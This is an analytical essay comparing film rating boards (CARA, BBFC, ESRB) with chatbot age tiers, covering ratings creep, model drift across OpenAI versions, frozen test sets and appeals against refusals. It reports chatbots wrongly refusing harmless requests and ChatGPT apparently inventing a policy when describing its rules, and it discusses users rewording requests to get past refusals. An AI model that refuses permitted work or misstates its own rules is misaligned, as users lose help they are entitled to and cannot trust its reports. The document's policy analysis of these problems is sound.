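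Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson (2017), of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, extended the count to 2015 in *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*. They found that gun violence in popular PG-13 films was still increasing and exceeded the level in R-rated ones.

In *Trends of Violence in Movies During the Past Half Century*, Fotouhi and colleagues (2024) searched the subtitles of more than 160,000 English-language films from 1970 to 2020 for forms of "kill" and "murder". Characters used these words more often over time, even in films that weren't about crime. This suggests that filmmakers were producing more violent material, but it doesn't show whether CARA's standard changed.

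The gun studies have a similar problem. Suppose a board always gives bloodless spy films a PG-13, and the other popular PG-13 films are comedies without guns. If five of the 20 PG-13 hits in one decade are spy films and 15 of the 20 in the next are, average gun violence triples even though the board's standards haven't changed. The comparison with R-rated films is also weaker than it looks, because several R-rated hits from 2009 onwards were comedies, such as *The Hangover* and *Bridesmaids*, rated R for sex and swearing.

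A direct test of creep would have today's raters judge old films without knowing the original ratings. American re-ratings come close, but they aren't blind and the scale may have changed. CARA moved *Midnight Cowboy* from X to R in 1971 without requiring a cut, but the age limit for R had risen from 16 to 17 the year before, so an R kept out more teenagers than it had when the film first came out.

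The evidence that PG-13 films became more violent is strong. Thompson and Yokota's results also suggest that the board became more lenient, though nobody has measured how much of the increase in violence this explains.

### Why a tier might loosen

Studios have a financial reason to test the upper limit of PG-13, since an R rating keeps out many teenagers. A studio can cut the blood from a gunfight but leave the rest of the scene intact. If the board accepts the result, other studios can copy it. Over time, PG-13 can come to include content its designers didn't intend, even if each decision was reasonable.

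Raters may also get used to what they watch. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies* (2014), Romer, Jamieson and colleagues showed 1,000 American parents six short scenes of violence or sex from popular films and asked after each scene for the youngest age at which a child should see the film. The average age fell from 16.9 years after the first scene to 13.9 after the last for violence, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex.

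A drop of three years over six scenes is large, and CARA's raters watch about three films a day. Romer and colleagues also found that parents who often watched films became lenient about violence more readily. But the experiment lasted minutes, so it can't show that the effect persists for years. Unlike the parents in the experiment, raters see whole films and discuss them with colleagues. CARA limits raters to seven years, which should help if they become lenient on the job, but not if they arrive already used to strong films.

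A board that tries to match parents' opinion can loosen its ratings over time, because the films it rates also shift that opinion. Suppose parents tolerate violence up to 50 on a 100-point scale, and each year studios release films two points above parents' current limit. If seeing those films closes a quarter of the gap, parents' tolerance rises by half a point a year, or five points in a decade. The tier would loosen with it, even if the board matched parents' opinion perfectly every year.

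### When the standard should move

The best reply to complaints about creep is that CARA's standard is supposed to move. Its raters estimate what most American parents would think, so if parents become more relaxed about swearing, a board that kept its 1992 limits would rate films incorrectly. On this view, the strength of a tier's content can't show that the tier has failed. Showing that would require asking today's parents whether today's films have the right rating.

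Such evidence doesn't fully support the board. In CARA's own 2025 survey, most parents thought the films they had seen were rated correctly, but most of those who disagreed thought the ratings were too lenient. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer and colleagues (2018) showed parents scenes of gun violence from PG-13 films. Parents thought the films were suitable from about age 15 when the violence seemed justified and from about 16 when it didn't. Both ages are above 13, though a violent scene may seem stronger on its own than in the full film.

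British standards have loosened in some cases and tightened in others. The BBFC refused *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre* a certificate in 1975 and passed it uncut for adults in 1999. It has also raised some ratings when distributors resubmitted old films. *Watership Down* went from U, the lowest tier, to PG in 2022 for violence, threat and language, and *Mary Poppins* went from U to PG in 2024 for discriminatory language. *Flash Gordon* went from PG to 12A in 2020, partly because of racial stereotypes.

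These films aren't a random sample, because the board only reconsiders a film when someone submits it. But each film received a different tier for the same material, a comparison the gun studies can't provide. The changes also follow public opinion on particular subjects. The BBFC consulted about 12,000 people for its 2024 guidelines. It became stricter on some violence and sexual content but more lenient on cannabis, so a single measure of leniency would have missed these opposite changes.

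The reply is weaker where the board's own decisions shape parents' views. Parents may accept more gunfights partly because two decades of PG-13 films have accustomed them to gunfights. A board has no neutral way to decide how much of that change to follow, but it can at least detect the change and tell parents about it.

### The dispute over harm

Researchers also disagree about whether more violent films hurt anyone. Dillon and Bushman (2017), in *Effects of Exposure to Gun Violence in Movies on Children's Interest in Real Guns*, had children aged 8 to 12 watch part of a PG film with the guns either left in or edited out. The children then played in a room with a real but disabled handgun hidden in a cabinet. Those who had seen the guns held the handgun longer and pulled its trigger more often. The result is worrying for families who keep guns at home, but playing with a gun in a laboratory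 is different from becoming violent.

*PG-13 Rated Movie Violence and Societal Violence* (Ferguson and Markey, 2019) found no sign that violence in PG-13 films was associated with more violence in society. The American homicide rate roughly halved between 1991 and 2012 while gun violence in these films was rising. This rules out an effect large enough to outweigh everything else, but not a small one, because policing, drug markets and many other things also changed.

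Ratings creep is a problem for parents even if the films are harmless. A father who dislikes gunfights for reasons of taste or religion still needs to know how much gun violence a PG-13 film can contain.

### How models change between versions

A film stays the same after it is rated, but a chatbot may answer a request that it refused three months earlier. In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent 100 sensitive questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and again in June. Although users would have seen the same model names in both months, GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%.

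Developers sometimes change a model's limits on purpose, by rewriting a policy or moving a threshold, and sometimes as a side effect of training. Training that makes a model more helpful with chemistry homework may also make it more willing to discuss explosives, and training it to resist manipulation may make it refuse chemistry students. Drift can therefore increase over-refusal as well as exposure to harmful content, even when the written tiers stay the same.

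OpenAI began publishing tests for its teenage tier on August 6, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores in six areas for two versions of the model, Sol and the smaller Luna. Each score is the share of test cases in which the model follows the rules for under-18s. The table converts the scores to failure rates.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
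|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 11.2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Eating disorders | 36.3% | 36.5% | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 29.5% | 27.5% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| Gore | 21.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 7.3% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Self-harm | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The first two columns show how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. GPT-5.5 Instant failed the sexual-content test about a third as often after its updates, and most of that improvement came in May. Most of the later changes were also improvements, though failures on emotional reliance rose slightly.

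Failure rates varied more on OpenAI's tests of content that its general policies disallow. GPT-5.3 Instant failed 18.8% of the gore cases and the original GPT-5.5 Instant failed 39.6%. The rate then fell to 20.3% in May and 17.3% in June before rising to 23.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On sexual content, Sol failed 8.6% of the general cases, compared with 3.0% for the June model, even though it did slightly better on the teenage test. One tier can loosen while another tightens, so a developer has to test each separately. OpenAI runs these general tests without the extra filters in its products, one of which is meant to stop graphic erotica from reaching users.

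### Hard cases and ordinary conversations

OpenAI draws the under-18 cases from some of the most difficult real conversations and includes attempts to trick the model. It warns against treating the results as estimates of how often failures happen in typical use, so a failure rate of 19% on eating disorders doesn't mean that one in five conversations about food goes wrong.

OpenAI tests ordinary use separately. In July it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content didn't materially change the risk because the rate was still low, though the increase would add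 200,000 such replies per billion.

This replay detects drift well because both models answer the same conversations. When OpenAI tested the method by replaying GPT-5.5 against its own record, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, smaller than the predicted 1.4-fold rise in sexual content. But the replay includes only users who let OpenAI use their data, and it leaves out conversations with images. It covered ordinary traffic as a whole, so its result can't be applied directly to teenagers. A developer also needs to test hard cases, since a rare failure with a suicidal fourteen-year-old could go unnoticed in an average over millions of routine requests.

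### The GPT-6 results

In September, OpenAI reported that its larger GPT-6 Astra model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six under-18 tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, the two areas where GPT-5.6 had failed most often. OpenAI had built the rules for teenage users into Astra's later training, which is a plausible reason for the improvement.

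OpenAI's choice of test cases could also make new models look better. It built its general tests around conversations that existing models had handled badly, and it draws the teenage cases from difficult conversations too. Suppose two models each fail 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer tests both only on the requests that the first model failed, the second will fail just 10% of them and look far safer, although the two are equally safe. The effect is smaller if the cases come from several older models, and a test set that wasn't chosen for past failures would avoid it.

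According to an unconfirmed report, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on the under-18 sexual-content test after an update in October. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 in August. If the October figure is correct and the tests match, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%, which is easy to overlook because the score fell by only eight points.

However, in September OpenAI found that GPT-6 Luna beat its GPT-5.6 counterpart on every under-18 test except self-harm, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those tests included sexual content, so either the October update made the model worse in that category or something about the test changed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from different system cards generally aren't directly comparable.

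Chance could also explain some of the gap. Two equally good models could plausibly have failure rates of 1.6% and 9.6% if each were tested on 50 cases, but almost certainly not if each were tested on 250. OpenAI's August results suggest that the teenage test sets are small. The failure rate on eating disorders fell by 17 percentage points between the June model and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. In a simple two-sample test, a change that large would normally be significant with about 50 cases per model.

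The reported fall is therefore a good reason to test GPT-6 Luna again, but it isn't enough to show that the teenage tier loosened. Astra's gains are better evidence because OpenAI compared both models in one system card, but they concern a different model.

The under-18 scores also measure only whether an answer is safe, so a model could improve its scores by refusing more. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall, but suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores on resisting manipulation reflect a general tendency to refuse. Luna's behaviour also drifted on harmless biology questions, where the share it wrongly refused rose from 1.1% in GPT-5.6 to 4.2% in GPT-6, and a student would notice this change before a safety test detected it.

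### A frozen reference set

A developer can detect drift by giving every release the same test. The Youth AI Safety Institute did something similar around the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's default model on August 6, near the end of the first round of testing. Fewer answers named a hotline in the later testing, and the cause could have been the new model, the teenage settings or both. A developer can tell such effects apart by running the prompts after each change.

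To build the set, the developer should collect requests for every tier and category, including many close to a threshold and plenty of harmless ones to catch over-refusal. Some should be long conversations, because a model may follow the rules at first and stop following them after an hour. The developer then stores the requests with the first model's answers and keeps both out of all future training, because a model trained on them can pass the test without behaving better elsewhere.

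At each release, the new model answers the same requests as earlier versions, and a judge model scores both the new answers and the stored earlier ones for severity. The judge must be an exact copy of the original, with the same instructions and settings, because a judge that its supplier keeps updating may also drift. An unchanged judge will repeat its old mistakes, but any change in the average score should come from the answers.

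People also score both sets of answers, mixed together and unlabelled. For the teenage tier, these people should be parents, newly recruited each time, because scores from an unchanged judge can show a shift in the model's answers but not in parents' standards. The figures below are invented averages on a 100-point severity scale.

| | Frozen judge | Parents at the first release | Parents at the new release |
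|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| New answers | 36 | Not yet written | 32 |

The frozen judge and the new parents both score the new answers six points higher than the stored ones (32 against 26 for the parents), so the model has become more explicit. But the new parents also score the stored answers four points lower than the first parents did, so parents have become more tolerant. A developer that only asked parents about its current answers would see a rise from 30 to 32 and might conclude that little had changed.

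The 2014 film experiment suggests that a parent's judgment can shift by three years over six scenes, so a parent who scores 200 answers in an afternoon may finish with a different standard. Each parent should see only a few answers, in random order, and the developer should check whether later scores are lower than earlier ones.

The set also has to be large enough to reveal small changes. A developer needs about 600 cases per model in that category to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 5%. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same cases and the developer compares the results case by case. With a small set, the developer can still detect a sudden, large rise in failures but would miss gradual creep for several releases.

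A frozen test set eventually becomes outdated as slang changes and models learn to pass every case. OpenAI replaced its earlier standard tests because models had learned to pass them. When a developer replaces a set, it should run the old and new sets together for at least one release to tell a change in the test from a change in the model. OpenAI has kept an under-18 section in later publications, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If each publication reported a score on the same set of cases, parents could track the teenage tier from release to release.

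When the check shows drift, the developer can retrain the model or change the tier to match parents' new views. If it changes the tier, it should announce the change and date the new version, as the BBFC does with its guidelines. A parent who chose the teenage setting in 2026 could then find out what it allows in 2028.

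## Disputes over ratings and appeals against refusals

Distributors can formally appeal a CARA film rating they think is too strict. A chatbot user who gets an unreasonable refusal can usually only mark the answer as bad or reword the request.

### How a filmmaker contests a rating

Most disputes never reach an appeal. Distributors can recut the film instead, and those outside the MPA can release it unrated.

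Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its rating, and only for the next less restrictive one. The appeal costs 10% of the original rating fee, with a minimum of $250. Each version of a film gets one appeal, and no film gets more than two.

Studio and cinema executives make up most of the appeals board. At least nine members normally watch the film, then hear 15 minutes of argument from each side and ten minutes of reply. Neither side may mention what the rating would cost the distributor or how other countries rated the film. Members vote by secret ballot. They may vote to overturn the rating only if they find it "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that tier. Overturning it takes two-thirds of the votes.

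A film can therefore lose its appeal even when most of the board thinks its rating is wrong. In October 2022, the board's vote on Brandon Cronenberg's horror film *Infinity Pool* was tied, so the film kept its NC-17 rating (CARA, 2022). American cinemas showed an R-rated cut.

Distributors rarely appeal film ratings. According to the MPAA, they appealed 428 of 29,791 ratings between 1968 and 2018 and won 165 times. Successful appeals were therefore 0.6% of all ratings and 39% of appeals, but neither figure measures how often the raters were wrong, because distributors appeal when they think they can win, and many who disagree with a rating cut the film instead. More recently there have usually been fewer than five appeals a year, according to CARA (2024).

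Parents can't appeal a rating they think is too lenient. In 1997 the appeals board lowered *My Best Friend's Wedding* from R to PG-13 despite a harsh expletive. Joan Graves, who later chaired CARA, recalled in the Associated Press article *Confusion, criticism swirl around ratings system* that parents "felt so betrayed". Since a successful appeal can only loosen a rating, appeals could contribute to ratings creep, although so few appeals succeed that the effect is probably small.

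### What an NC-17 costs

A film rated NC-17 loses adult viewers as well as children, because many cinemas won't book it. GamesRadar+ (2023) quoted Cronenberg as saying "you can't actually market a film" with the rating. *Showgirls* (1995), the biggest NC-17 release, took about $20 million in American cinemas, less than half its budget.

Piepenburg (2018), in *Not Yet Rated*, cites research showing that films rated G, PG or PG-13 averaged $67 million in American cinemas between 2000 and 2011, compared with $34 million for films rated R or NC-17. The rating may not explain the whole difference, because family films often have larger budgets. NC-17 films are too rare to affect the lower average much.

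Few distributors accept an NC-17. The Los Angeles Times article *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018) reports that CARA had last assigned one in 2015, not counting films such as *Sausage Party* that their makers re-edited. The MPAA created the tier for serious adult films, but in practice it mostly serves as a threat that pushes them into R. An adult tier for chatbots could fail in the same way if app stores refused to carry products that offered it.

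### Appeals over sex and swearing

*Blue Valentine* (2010), a drama about a failing marriage, received an NC-17 over a scene in which a husband performs oral sex on his wife. The Weinstein Company appealed, and the appeals board lowered the rating to R without requiring a cut. *Black Swan*, released the same month, had a similar scene between two women and was already rated R. Appeal hearings are confidential and the board doesn't publish its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether that comparison mattered, and directors with similar scenes could learn only that an R was possible.

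*Bully* (2011), a documentary about children tormented by their classmates, received an R because the children swear. Teenagers therefore couldn't see a film about people their own age without an adult. About half a million people signed a student's petition against the rating, but the appeal failed by one vote. The Weinstein Company released the film unrated, then got a PG-13 by cutting some of the expletives, while leaving a scene of abuse on a school bus intact.

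*Philomena* (2013), about an elderly Irishwoman searching for the son she had to give up, contains two harsh expletives, one more than PG-13 usually allows. CARA rated it R, and the appeals board lowered it to PG-13 with no cuts. Counting expletives had given a quiet drama the same rating as many slasher films. But the board's decision wasn't necessarily closer to parents' opinion than the original rating. In CARA's 2025 survey, fewer than half of parents thought a film with even one such word could be PG-13.

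The board also doesn't have to follow its own earlier decisions. In 2005 it gave *Gunner Palace*, a documentary about American soldiers in Iraq, a PG-13 despite about 40 uses of the word that later gave *Bully* an R. Distributors may cite earlier films, but the rules require members to disregard a comparison if parents' values have probably changed since, or if the other film wasn't comparable as a whole. This lets the board consider context but makes its decisions hard to predict.

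### Manhunt 2

British law gave the makers of *Manhunt 2* a stronger kind of appeal. The player in this game escapes from an asylum and kills people in graphic detail. The BBFC refused the game a certificate in June 2007, which made it illegal to sell in Britain even to adults, and refused a revised version in October.

The developer, Rockstar, took the revised version to the Video Appeals Committee, a separate body that hears appeals under the Video Recordings Act. The committee sided with Rockstar by four votes to three. The BBFC went to the High Court, which ruled in January 2008 that the committee had misread the Act's test of harm by looking for evidence of actual harm, when the Act also covers harm that a game might cause. The committee reconsidered the case under the correct test and sided with Rockstar again in March, and the BBFC gave the game an 18 rating.

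The court clarified the test for every later case, whereas a CARA appeal normally settles only the rating of one film. CARA's appeals board can tell the heads of the MPA and the cinema owners' association that a rule may need clarifying in light of a case, but those two decide whether to change it. The British process took nine months, though, which is workable for a game but too long for a user who wants help with a short story tonight.

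In the United States, *Manhunt 2* first received an "adults only" rating from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the games industry's ratings body. Sony and Nintendo didn't allow games with that rating on their consoles, so Rockstar toned the game down to get an M (Mature) rating. No law required this, but the effect was much like that of an NC-17 rating for a film.

### Sex, violence and secrecy

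The documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006) attacked CARA for its secrecy and its treatment of sex. Its director, Kirby Dick, hired a private investigator to identify the anonymous raters and reported that several had no school-age children, contrary to the association's stated policy. CARA gave an early cut of the documentary an NC-17 because it included sexual clips from other films. Dick appealed and lost, then added the appeal to the film and released it unrated.

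In the documentary, Kimberly Peirce describes getting an R for *Boys Don't Cry*. Flavorwire's *10 Movies That Could Have Been Rated NC-17* reports that Peirce had to trim a graphic rape scene only slightly but cut a tender sex scene extensively.

Ron Leone tested the charge more systematically in *Contemplating Ratings* (2002) by comparing NC-17 and unrated films with their R-rated cuts. The footage missing from the R-rated versions was more often sexual than violent. Because the versions are of the same film, the missing scenes show fairly directly what a distributor had to remove. But directors may have filmed more sex than violence near the boundary, so the comparison can't show that CARA would treat equally strong sexual and violent scenes differently. A 2015 count of rating descriptors by the data scientist Seth Kadish fits Leone's result. "Violence" was most common in R-rated films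 and sexual terms in NC-17 films, according to Giddy's *How 'NC-17' Became a Scarlet Letter*.

CARA's main defence is that it reflects parents' standards rather than setting them, and its surveys show that American parents worry more about sex than violence. Graves told the Associated Press that raters treat graphic gay and straight sex scenes alike. But Graves added that a gay kiss might get a PG-13 where a straight kiss would get a PG, because many parents might feel that younger children were unfamiliar with homosexuality.

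Dick, in *Rated R for ridiculous*, asked whether the association would also reflect parents' standards if those standards were racist. A board that only predicts majority opinion has no good answer. An AI developer can avoid the problem by deciding in advance that some characteristics, such as the sex or race of the people in a scene, can't affect its tier, whatever a survey of parents finds. If a user shows that changing only one of these characteristics changes the result, their appeal should succeed automatically.

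In January 2007 the association announced that filmmakers could cite other films on appeal, but ratings officials would not promise to follow precedent, according to Benton Institute's *Hollywood Rethinks Its Ratings Process* (2007). The association also appointed a liaison to advise filmmakers on scripts before shooting and agreed to name its senior raters. Its head, Dan Glickman, said in CBS News' *Movie Ratings System To Be Overhauled* that the association had been preparing the changes since 2004 and that the documentary hadn't prompted them. Dick welcomed the right to cite other films but called the other changes cosmetic.

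It is reasonable to keep CARA's raters anonymous because anonymity protects them from lobbying. Anonymity is harder to justify for the appeals board, whose members mostly work for companies with a financial interest in ratings. The rules bar members from cases in which their own company has an interest, but the public can't easily check whether they comply.

A judge had made similar criticisms in 1990, when Miramax sued over the X rating for Pedro Almodóvar's *Atame!*. According to Piepenburg, Justice Charles Ramos ruled against Miramax but described the ratings as censorship and criticised CARA for using unqualified raters and tolerating violence more than sex. Under the association's current rules, such disputes go to mediation and then binding arbitration, so another public judgment like this is unlikely.

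### Trimming a film and rewording a request

Directors often cut just enough to get the rating they want. Paul Verhoeven submitted *RoboCop* eight times and removed 30 seconds before it got an R, according to /Film's *R-Rated Movie Scenes We Never Got To See In The Original Cut*. The A.V. Club's *From Midnight Cowboy to Blonde* reports that Stanley Kubrick got *A Clockwork Orange* changed from X to R by replacing 30 seconds of sexual material with less explicit footage. Changes this small may make little difference to a parent, but any tiered system has films just on either side of a boundary.

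Distributors often restore the removed footage later. The director Wayne Kramer complained in his *In My Opinion* that within months they released unrated cuts on DVD, where teenagers could get them more easily than in a cinema.

Chatbot users also make small changes until they get the result they want. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time, and the outcome for each new wording is independent. A user who tries ten wordings will get an answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence will usually help, so a refusal rate measured on single requests overstates how well a limit holds.

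Recutting a film makes it at least slightly milder, but rewording a request may not change the answer, as with o3 and the pyrotechnic charge. The system should therefore score its draft answer as well as the request. If a reworded request produces a milder scene, the user has done what Kubrick did and should get the scene. If it produces essentially the same answer the system just refused to give, the new wording should matter only if it adds relevant information, such as that "kill it" refers to a frozen program.

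CARA's chair can space out screenings of successive cuts so that raters don't become less sensitive to the material. Similarly, after several refusals, a developer could have an answer checked by a separate model that hasn't seen the user's earlier arguments.

### An appeal for refusals

Rewording a refused request is a poor substitute for an appeal, because it works best for people who know how to phrase things, and the developer learns little about its mistakes. The table shows an alternative for content that the developer grades by audience.

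| Who appeals | What they contest | Who reviews it | If the appeal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One refusal | A second model, then a person if the result is unclear | The user gets the answer |
| Writer | Refusals within a longer work | A person who reads the surrounding chapters | The permission covers similar scenes in that work |
| Operator | A pattern of refusals in its product | The developer's policy staff | The developer corrects the model or the setting |
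| Parent, or a person shown in an image | An answer that was too permissive | The developer's policy staff | The developer tightens the limit or removes the image |

Writers need their own way to appeal refusals because a chatbot may see only the bloodiest page of a novel, whereas CARA judges a film as a whole. Parents and people shown in images also need a way to complain, because users rarely report that a chatbot was too permissive.

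Each refusal should come with a reason the user can act on. If the system refuses a novelist's amputation scene, it could explain that the scene exceeds the current limit for injury detail and that the novelist can turn on graphic content, accept a milder version or appeal. For refusals over misuse, the system should name the category but not the exact detail that triggered the refusal, since revealing that detail would help people get around the rule.

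The reason given for a refusal should come from the system's records, not from the model's own account of its policy. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, calls for an adult mode that checks users' ages. One user in the thread had asked ChatGPT about the erotica that Sam Altman had promised adults in October 2025, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. OpenAI later shelved the feature, so ChatGPT's answer was closer to what happened than Altman's promise, but the user had no way of knowing whether ChatGPT was describing a real rule or inventing one. A single post can't show how common such contradictions are.

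CARA's "clearly erroneous" test would be too strict for appeals against refusals. It makes sense to defer to at least five parents who have watched a whole film and discussed it, but not to a filter that scored a paragraph in a fraction of a second. The reviewer should decide the case from scratch under the written policy.

People can't review every refusal, but they may only need to review the appeals that a model can't settle. Suppose a product refuses 100,000 requests a day and users appeal 2% of them. If a second model settles 90% of those 2,000 appeals, 200 remain. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work a day, or five full-time reviewers. Users would have to let a person read the conversation, and some with a good case would decline.

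The developer should borrow CARA's limit of one appeal per version, or users will treat appeals as another way to keep retrying a refused request. It should also let users cite earlier answers, as filmmakers can cite earlier films. If the chatbot wrote a comparable scene last week, either that answer or today's refusal is probably a mistake, unless the policy has changed. Individual users shouldn't be able to appeal fixed limits, such as the ban on help with weapons that could kill thousands. A researcher with a real need should apply for verified access instead.

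### Whether a ruling changes the rule

When CARA's appeals board lowers a film's rating, the new rating applies to every later viewer. Reversing a refusal helps only one user, and the model will probably make the same mistake with the next user. The developer therefore has to find out why the model refused.

Suppose 40 novelists appeal refusals to write battlefield surgery scenes, and 30 win because the policy already allowed their scenes. The model or filter is misapplying the policy, so the developer should retrain the model or adjust the filter. If the reviewers instead reject most of the appeals but think the policy is too strict, the policy staff should reconsider it. A reviewer shouldn't change it in the middle of a case, because identical requests would then get different answers depending on the reviewer.

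A model trained only on successful appeals would become more permissive over time, because nearly all of those appeals will show that the system was too strict. Users who got what they wanted had no reason to appeal. To balance the training, developers should also have people review a random sample of the answers the system allowed and include the overly permissive ones.

It should also publish a short, anonymised summary of each ruling that settles a new point, so that writers can predict what the system will allow.

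### Who should run an AI ratings body

A developer has the records and can review appeals quickly, but it is also judging its own system. Meta tried to address this conflict of interest on social media by funding an Oversight Board with outside members. Meta must follow the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. The board can take few cases. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and decided just over 50.

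An industry body could apply the same standard to several companies and enforce it much as the ESRB does. The ESRB's raters rely on material that publishers submit, including the most extreme parts of a game, and a publisher that hides something serious risks a fine of up to $1 million. No submission could cover every answer a chatbot might give, so an AI ratings body would also have to run its own tests.

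Industry bodies may go easy on the companies that fund them. The FTC, an outside investigator, looked at 44 films rated R for violence and found in 2000 that studios had marketed 80% of them to under-17s, according to Piepenburg. CARA's ratings may have been accurate, but the studios were advertising those films to the teenagers the ratings were supposed to restrict.

Independent raters such as the Youth AI Safety Institute have less reason to protect developers, and the institute found failures in ChatGPT for Teens that OpenAI hadn't publicised. But it had to test from outside, without OpenAI's records, and it can't order OpenAI to make changes.

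An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes voluntary AI ratings modelled on the MPA's. Developers would submit their systems for independent evaluation and could earn labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". Either a body of experts or an industry coalition would write the ratings. Developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics would share control of the group and serve staggered terms. State attorneys general could pursue companies that misrepresented a rating.

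The article argues that this would be better than differing state laws, which small companies can least afford to follow. It attributes the MPA's success to public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations. The FTC's findings suggest that reputation alone wasn't enough, so the attorneys general are an important part of the proposal. A voluntary scheme also does little about companies that don't join, unless app stores or schools require a rating, as most cinemas do.

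The proposed labels would apply to whole products. A "child-safe" label might help a parent choose a chatbot, but it wouldn't help a novelist whose scene the chatbot had refused. The proposal includes public comment and review but no procedure for individual appeals. A rating would need an expiry date or a new test after each major update.

The developer should handle individual appeals against refusals, because only it can answer within minutes. An outside body should rate the product, check a random sample of the developer's appeal decisions and publish how often it disagrees. It would need funding that the developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report, and access to the developer's records.
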